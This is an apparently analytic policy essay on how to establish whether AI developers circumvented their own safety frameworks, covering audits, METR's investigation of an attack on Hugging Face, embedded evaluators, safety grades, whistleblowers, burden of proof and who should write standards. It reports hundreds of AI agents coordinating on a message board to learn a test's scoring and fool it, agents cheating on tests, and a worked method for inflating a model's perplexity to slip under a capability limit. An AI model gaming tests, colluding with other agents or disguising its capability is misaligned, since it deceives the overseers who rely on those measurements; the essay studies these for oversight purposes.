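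The rule also has to cover how to score awkward cases, such as cheating. When METR (2026) measured the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A developer testing for danger could get a lower score by counting every cheating attempt as a failure, and could describe that method accurately. If it chose the method after comparing the results, the developer would still have selected its score.

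### What a frontier AI audit would add

Outsiders cannot count undisclosed runs from a system card, but an auditor with access to records of computing use might find them. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of this kind. By their definition, third parties use deep and secure access to non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

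Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or tampering, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Of these comparisons, the one with the company's own policies would expose a breach. Auditors would also examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions, because they would learn little about how the company uses a model by testing it in isolation.

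Auditors' access would depend on the purpose of the audit. It could include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the findings:

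- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The auditor still depends heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses particular systems.
- AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, brings more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

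An auditor today can detect circumvention by finding something like Egret's pilot or an unexplained change to a monitor, but cannot rule it out. A clean report at AAL-1 means that the auditor found nothing in what the company provided. Egret would probably get one if its managers handed over the ten days of results and left out the pilot.

An audit is also weaker evidence if the auditor needs the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial relationships, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry. They also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, and an official body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would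 be natural candidates to do the audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits, although their proposals would also restrict people like themselves.

They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. For example, an auditor's approval of Heron's tests in March would not apply to Egret's tests in September.

### What METR could establish about the July attack

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access after a serious incident. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data or pointed out gaps in it.

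OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. The three couldn't read that much text, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In a shorter account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) puts Sol's share of the activity in the attack at about 5%.

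With this material, METR could reconstruct what the agents did almost hour by hour. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. By comparing the agents' reasoning with their messages, it could also correct the early explanation that they were mainly trying to steal the test's answers. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. An outsider could not have worked out this motive from the damage at Hugging Face.

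The investigation is much less useful for judging OpenAI. The parties agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models were involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they concealed anything or collaborated with each other. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. METR could not run experiments on the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use.

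METR therefore established which models took part and what they did, but not which safeguards had been running, what the staff knew or why they let the test continue. The account of the June 27 alert matters most for deciding whether OpenAI circumvented its isolation, and it comes from OpenAI. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. That is a real check, but it does not show the public which findings the advisers tested or what evidence they saw.

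OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained more than a hundred extracts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. In a footnote, METR adds that it was aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had the same concern, because it would not have needed an invitation.

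In late July, just before it agreed the terms of this investigation, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. According to The Decoder, the central questions would be what motives drove a model's misbehaviour and how training produced those motives. To judge the developer's conduct as well as the model's, investigators would need to ask who received each alert and what they did about it.

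### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An investigator who arrives after an incident sees only what the company has kept and chooses to provide. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company under continuing terms, might notice at the time that a safeguard is missing. Apollo Research made the case for embedded assessors in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that tests on a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use, and that they don't check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work, but its argument fits the July attack, which grew out of an internal test.

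In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) later reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Another source said that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can include what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

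The agreements that followed differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | Six staff, for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Defined access covering training, testing and internal deployment |
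| Publication | Results of its risk assessments, and whether redactions affected them | Findings on released models only, and whether restrictions affected them | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
| Company's control | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

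Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that it can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

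Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offered mixed evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

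That assessment examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which bears directly on the research threshold that Anthropic rewrote three times this year. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgment. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's alone, but it does not allow anyone else to check the result.

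OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail and describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

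The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The model that did most of the damage in July was internal-only. Under the same terms, an assessor who had discovered its behaviour in June could have told OpenAI and the board committee, but not the public. SB 53 does not require a public transparency report on such a model either. OpenAI can fairly argue that details of an unreleased model are among its most valuable secrets, and that telling the board committee is better than telling no one. But if the committee did nothing, the assessor still could not publish the findings.

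NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's separate pledge under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the parties have not settled its terms.

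A developer can also decline outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September. A developer that can choose its testers can avoid the one most likely to find a problem, but refusing a voluntary test is not evidence of circumvention.

### Why a good grade does not show that safeguards ran

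Several outside groups compare developers' safety practices. The most elaborate recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The summer edition covers nine companies. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material such as system cards and research papers, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

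| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The grades are a reasonable guide to how seriously each company presents its safety work. The reviewers also made some useful criticisms, writing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

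The grades are weak evidence of compliance. The marks for safety frameworks mostly reflect how the rules are designed, such as how a company identifies and treats risks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks without publishing one, because the reviewers gave some credit for Chinese regulation. The risk assessment area is meant to cover companies' actions rather than their promises, but the evidence still comes largely from what they chose to report.

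OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. About five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from one of those tests. The grade may still have been right, since OpenAI did run many tests, but the institute's method would not have revealed that the monitoring did not cover them. The reviewers did not need to see any logs to give OpenAI the good advice that it should assess the risks of internal deployment before wide internal use.

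The graders' judgments also call for some caution. Each grader could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the graders disagreed. One of the seven leads Encode, which has publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework, so she is not a neutral judge of OpenAI, though she may be right about it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour by agents across the major companies. But METR was assessing the risk from agents used inside the companies, not whether each company had kept its own rules.

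There is little research on compliance reviews. Brundage and colleagues describe what such a review should cover, and Anthropic commissions a review of its main procedures about once a year, but neither measures how often developers across the industry comply. One direct method would be to list a developer's promises and check a sample of each. If the developer promised continuous monitoring, the reviewer could pick twenty dates at random and ask for the monitor's records. Twenty complete records would not prove that the monitor always ran, but if it had been off on a tenth of days, the chance of missing every gap would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. With fifty dates, the chance would fall below 1%. The reviewer would have to choose the dates, because the developer could easily pick twenty days with complete records.

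Reviewers may still have to rely on the company's answers to some questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions that METR asked OpenAI for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR writes that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. A written answer is weaker evidence than a log, but unlike a vague framework, it commits the company to a specific statement that a document or a witness can later contradict.

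### Whistleblowers

Staff testimony is most valuable for establishing what the developer knew and why it acted, because an employee may be the only person who can explain a gap in the records. For example, if a log shows that a monitor stopped at 2 p.m. on Friday, someone who was in the room might report that the manager said to leave it off until training had finished.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection may not cover an ordinary engineer who notices that a monitor is off, although that engineer could be the best witness. A company's conduct can also weaken its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable, but said that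 the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

A whistleblower can be sincere but wrong. Someone on one team may not know that another team had installed a replacement safeguard, and a person who warned of a disaster is likely to remember the warning as clearer than it was. Resentment or a stake in a rival can also bias an account. Investigators should still use the account to find documents, and then rely on the documents where they exist.

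According to an anonymous report, someone had warned OpenAI about an attack like July's. That warning would be powerful evidence of knowledge if it named the shared service and reached the people running the test, but it would show very little if it was a general remark about training methods. Nobody outside the company can tell which it was without the message, its date and its recipients.

### Who has to prove it, and what missing records mean

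The amount of proof needed depends on the consequences of a finding. A journalist or an auditor can reasonably publish a well-supported suspicion if they label it as one. A civil court normally asks whether the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most accusations against developers so far would meet the first standard on some of the five facts, but not on knowledge.

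The diesel rules suggest dividing the burden of proof between the accuser and the developer. The accuser should first show which rule or safeguard applied and give solid evidence that protection was reduced. The developer should then have to show why, using records from the time. For Egret, the accuser would produce the two test plans and the pilot, and the managers would have to explain the cut. If the whole burden fell on the accuser, circumvention would be nearly impossible to prove, because the developer holds the records. Placing it all on the developer would be unfair, because it is hard to prove that one had no hidden motive, and a hostile official could demand explanations for every minor change.

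Missing records should sometimes count against a developer, but how much depends on how often innocent developers lose them. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer circumvented a safeguard, then finds that the relevant log is missing. If such logs are missing in 40% of guilty cases and 5% of innocent ones, the chance of guilt rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or 67%. If they are missing in 30% of innocent cases, it rises only to 25%. These rates are invented, but they show why a duty to keep records helps even an investigator who never reads most of them, since a missing log is stronger evidence of guilt when careful companies reliably keep one.

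Some gaps in the evidence have innocent causes. METR noted that its data on the July attack was missing a small fraction of the agents' activity, even though OpenAI was cooperating. Companies also delete data to protect users' privacy or to save money. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them.

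For AI developers, the presumption should be stronger for records that they had a clear duty to keep: the framework in force, every run of a threshold test, changes to safeguards, serious alerts and the reasons for exceptions. These take up little space compared with full transcripts, so storage cost is a poor excuse for losing them. If one is missing, the developer should have to prove the point that the record would have settled, but should be allowed to use other evidence, such as a backup or testimony from the engineer who made the change. If someone deleted the record after an alarm or an official request, an investigator should assume that it contained what the accuser says it did, unless the developer can show otherwise.

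## Who should write the standard that developers are judged by?

Suppose an investigator obtains every record about Egret, including both test plans, the pilot and the messages about the launch date. With these, the investigator could prove that the managers halved the testing, but not that five attempts fell short of "thorough", because nobody specified how many attempts thorough testing requires. An auditor would have the same problem. Gallagher thinks an auditor checking Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because in her view Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

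Five kinds of author could write something firmer.

| Author | How a rule gets made | Who pays | How fast it can change | How developers could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | Staff draft it and executives approve it | The company | Days | They already control it |
| Industry body | Members negotiate a common text | Members, through their dues | Months | A reluctant member can hold out for weaker wording |
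| Technical standards body | Committees of experts work towards consensus | Mostly the experts' employers, plus sales of the standards | About three years for a typical international standard | Large companies can afford to send more experts |
| Licensed private regulators | Each regulator devises its own way of securing outcomes that government sets | Developers, as the regulators' clients | Weeks or months | Developers can move to the most lenient regulator |
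| Public agency | Officials publish a proposal, take comments and issue a rule | Taxpayers, or fees on the industry | Often a year or more | Officials may rely on developers for information, or hope to work for them |

Dean Ball argues for leaving the details to companies because of their speed and expertise, and they have more of both than any other candidate. Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies bound by the standards should write them either.

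Having an industry body write the standard is the smallest step away from letting developers write their own. The Frontier Model Forum has surveyed how its members protect their models. It presents the results as a range of practices and adds that "other equally valid approaches exist", so the survey is useful to engineers but sets no requirement that a developer could breach. The White House Accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, has a similar weakness. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI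 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Defenders of industry bodies can cite nuclear power, but its operators faced two pressures that are weaker for AI developers. American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and its inspection ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Every operator knew that another accident anywhere might close its own reactors, and the institute was backed by a federal regulator that could shut a plant. Some AI developers, by contrast, might expect to gain customers from a rival's disgrace.

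Technical standards bodies are good at agreeing on definitions and ways of measuring things, and a company that sells in many countries may prefer one international standard to a dozen national ones. They are also slow. In 2023 the European Commission gave the European standards committees until April 2025 to write standards supporting the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, and the committees missed the deadline. The existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, mostly concerns how a company organises its work, so a developer could meet it without showing that its model is below any particular level of danger.

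The argument for having a public agency write the standard is that how much danger the public should bear is a political question, which technical experts have no special right to answer. California's agencies took this side in November when they recommended baseline safety standards for all developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have gone further and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

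An agency needs to understand a technology to write good rules for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An agency regulating AI without its own testers could similarly end up officially setting the standard while developers supplied most of its content.

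### The accounting model

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, has had the legal power to set accounting rules for public companies since the 1930s, but it leaves the writing to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit. The trustees of a parent foundation appoint the board's seven full-time members, who must cut their ties with previous employers.

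To make a rule, the board adds a question to its agenda and has its staff research it. It publishes a draft, takes comments from companies, auditors and investors, reconsiders the draft in public meetings and then votes. A rule needs four votes to pass. The SEC enforces the rule, and can overrule the board or write its own. Outside auditors check each company's accounts against the rules, and another body supervises the auditors. Companies can argue for the rules they want at every stage, but they can't vote.

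The board's independence took decades to build. Members of its predecessor served part-time and kept their other jobs, many of them at accounting firms. The profession replaced that body in 1973 after complaints that it was too close to those firms and their clients. The new board still depended partly on voluntary contributions from the companies and firms it affected. Congress ended that in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, by making public companies pay a fee based on their size. A similar levy on large developers could fund an AI board, so that none of them could threaten to stop paying.

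The arrangement has not protected the board from political pressure. In the early 1990s the board proposed that companies count stock options for employees as an expense. Companies complained to Congress, the Senate condemned the plan, and the board settled for disclosure in the notes to the accounts until 2004, when it required the expense. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress pressed the board to relax its rules on valuing assets at market prices. It voted to do so about three weeks later, whereas its new rule on leases took ten years. Companies that could not capture the board directly went to the politicians above it, and AI developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars could do the same.

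A board also needs people who understand the subject but do not work for the companies, and they are scarce in AI. The Carnegie Endowment's November report on California's law, by Ziosi and colleagues, illustrates the shortage. Since working on it, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves do not imply wrongdoing, but a board that recruited from this group would need to set cooling-off periods and pay enough for people to accept them.

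The largest difference is that accounting rules tell a company how to report a loss but do not forbid it to lose money. The accounting model therefore suits the measuring part of an AI standard, such as how to run a threshold test and which results to disclose. It is a poor guide to deciding how dangerous a released model is allowed to be. The SEC mostly leaves investors to decide how to respond to poor results, but people whom a dangerous model might harm have no comparable choice.

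### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private bodies a larger role. As Gallagher describes their idea, government would define the outcomes it wants, then license and oversee competing private regulators that develop the technical methods for achieving them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

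For Heron, the government might require that ordinary criminals cannot get expert hacking help from a released model. One regulator might require developers to check customers' identities. Another might let anyone use the model but require classifiers that block attacks, and tests that prove they work. If both methods achieve the government's outcome, developers will choose the one that costs less or annoys customers less, so a regulator can earn money by inventing better oversight. A public agency has little incentive to do this, and a developer's incentive is mostly to reduce oversight.

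The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. The usual example is credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could go to a competitor if they didn't like a rating. Many securities with top ratings later failed. The problem might be worse in frontier AI because there are only a handful of clients, so a regulator that lost OpenAI or Google could lose a large share of its income.

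Hadfield and Clark's reply is that government should license the regulators. Every regulator has to secure the same outcomes, and government can suspend or withdraw the licence of any that fails, so a reputation for leniency should become a liability. This works if government can see the outcomes. It can for common harms, because a lax regulator's clients would soon have a worse record.

Catastrophes are too rare for government to judge private regulators by their clients' safety records. Suppose a lax regulator's clients together have a 2% chance of causing one each year, and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.2% chance. Over five years, the lax regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record (0.98^5), against 99% for the strict one. Government would very probably renew both licences, and developers would by then have noticed which regulator was cheaper. To tell the two apart, officials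 would have to test the clients' models themselves and count near misses, such as an agent that escaped its sandbox but did no damage. That requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply. Officials could also weaken developers' incentive to shop for a lax regulator by assigning regulators to them, or by forbidding them to switch for several years.

Regulatory markets therefore look better suited to frequent, measurable harms than to those that safety frameworks address. California has moved slightly towards such markets with its September law on certifying independent organisations to review models, but reviewers who apply someone else's rules have less to compete over than those who write their own.

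### How Europe drafted its code

The European Union has already tried mixing public and company authorship. The AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage a Code of Practice, and the office began the work in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and officials from member states, met in four working groups. Thirteen independent experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, served as chairs and vice-chairs and wrote the code. They published three drafts, took comments on each, and issued the final text on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The Commission and the member states then judged it adequate.

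Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave developers more influence than other participants. The March 2025 draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to examine to a list of further risks to consider. Critics attributed changes like this to lobbying, though the drafters may have wanted to focus on dangers specific to the most capable models.

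Still, the code was more demanding than what most companies had written for themselves. It includes minimum testing practices and outside evaluation, which many of their frameworks lacked. It also took less than a year to write, which is fast for a document with so many contributors. Much of this is probably because independent experts drafted it, so a developer who objected had to persuade them and could not simply refuse to agree. The AI Act also let the Commission impose common rules if no adequate code was ready in time, so developers could not avoid rules by stalling.

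The developers kept strong leverage because they did not have to sign. The drafters knew that a code rejected by all of them would embarrass the Commission. Meta refused anyway, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The companies also kept the most important decision, since each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Europe's experience suggests that developers can help write a standard without ruining it if somebody else controls the text, and that they will concede more on how to test a model than on when they must stop.

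### How detailed should the standard be?

SB 53 leaves open how detailed safety frameworks should be. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices that California has to make early in carrying out the law, and they expect these choices to "ground how California manages risks for years to come". An official who accepts a paragraph on each subject in the first year will find it hard to demand ten pages in the third.

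A detailed standard makes a breach easier to prove, but it goes out of date and may discourage a company from promising more than it must. Specifying a method instead of a number avoids some of this conflict. For example, instead of requiring "ten attempts per challenge", which would have become outdated, the standard could require testers to keep doubling the number of attempts until another doubling adds less than five percentage points to the score.

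If Egret has a one-in-ten chance on each attempt, its expected score is 41% after five attempts, 65% after ten, 88% after twenty and 99% after forty. Under the doubling rule, the managers could not have stopped at five. If the model's score had levelled off after three attempts, they could have stopped early without asking anyone. The rule is precise enough for an auditor to check, and better tools would not make it obsolete. Testing could be expensive for a model that improves slowly over hundreds of attempts, so the standard would also need a maximum number of attempts and a way to estimate the score beyond it.

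A legislature or public agency should set the required outcome and the acceptable risk, in terms general enough to last. An independent board, modeled on those that set accounting standards, should write the detailed test procedures and update them every few months. The developer can choose its own safeguards, as long as they pass the tests. Companies would still have a strong voice in the procedures because they know most about testing, but they would not decide when a procedure was good enough.

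### A measure that invites gaming

Even an independent board would have to choose what to measure, and developers would then have a reason to improve their scores without improving safety. A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in November and December shows how quickly this problem arises.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggested perplexity as a measure, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation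 of model IQ". Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for using it eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own figures.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a test text has four tokens and one model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4, or 1.04. A better model that gives each of the four tokens a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity is e^0.69, or 2, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

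overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. That looks modest, but small gains compound. Over 100 tokens, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the model about three million times as likely to produce the exact text. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

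A limit on perplexity would have advantages. Perplexity is a number, so persuasive writing would help a developer less than it would in a safety case. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit on perplexity would not capture what reinforcement learning adds to a model, would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and would leave them free to find better training methods in the meantime.

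The first point follows from what the number covers. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning. A Chinese commentary by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, repeats figures from Kaplan's post, which compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of capability that Anthropic uses:

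| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Pachocki himself had acknowledged this gap and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less about the science than about how much to rely on the number.

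A limit would also give developers close to it a reason to make their models look worse at prediction than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives the correct token a probability of zero.

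A subtler version would be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to a few harmless tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens now has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to 0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.89. The developer would have made a model capable of groundbreaking mathematics look only slightly better than GPT-4. An auditor would see the trick at once in the token-by-token losses, but couldn't detect it from the average alone.

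Some distortions occur without bad intent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that developers split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. If a model's total loss on a 100-token passage is 76, the average loss per token is 0.76. If the same passage is split into 80 longer tokens, the average is 0.95, although the model predicts the passage exactly as well. A standard could fix this by averaging over characters. It would be harder to write a rule for a developer that changed its whole training method for good technical reasons and happened to raise its score.

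Larsen and colleagues share Kaplan's concern that, while a limit holds, developers could keep discovering better training methods without using them on a large model, then make a sudden leap when the limit loosened or someone broke it. They still support the proposal as a start, and expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and later versions of the standard to close the gaps. Their support assumes that a reasonable third party would settle disputes, but Pachocki did not name one. Constantin says that Altman and Brockman also left open where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the post as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

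That is too harsh, because publishing figures that competitors can use is more than a gesture. But so far the argument over the measure has been mainly between two of the companies it would bind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures, namely how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. An independent board could combine some of these with perplexity and with tests of the finished model. A developer would then have to distort several measurements at once, although the board would have to decide in advance what to do when the measurements conflict.

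### The minimum a standard must fix

The standard needs to define its terms, whoever writes it. OpenAI, for example, refers to "large-scale" internal deployment without defining it. A standard could define it by the number of staff with access or the hours that agents run each week. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer may stay just below it, but a threshold everyone knows beforehand is better than letting the developer choose one afterwards.

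The standard also needs a complete test procedure that covers which version of the model to test, with what tools and how many attempts, how to score cheating, and how to combine repeated runs. The procedure should be dated, and the version in force when testing begins should apply until the release decision.

Some rules will remain ambiguous, and the developer should not decide what they mean. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model ships. In accounting, a company unsure how to treat an unusual transaction can ask the SEC's staff before it files its accounts. When OpenAI "realized" that its rule was ambiguous, it could have asked a similar office and received an answer within, say, ten working days. The stricter reading should apply in the meantime, so that ambiguity never speeds up a release. If the office missed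 its deadline, the developer could use its own reading for that model only. The office should publish its answers, with secrets removed, so that the next developer can't claim the same doubt.

Exceptions also need a fixed form. The developer should log each one with its purpose, approver, substitute safeguard and end date, and send the entry to the regulator the same day. The entry should stay confidential, because a public list of missing safeguards would help attackers. If the safeguard stays off past the end date, the developer should have to file a new entry with a new reason, signed by someone more senior than the first approver.

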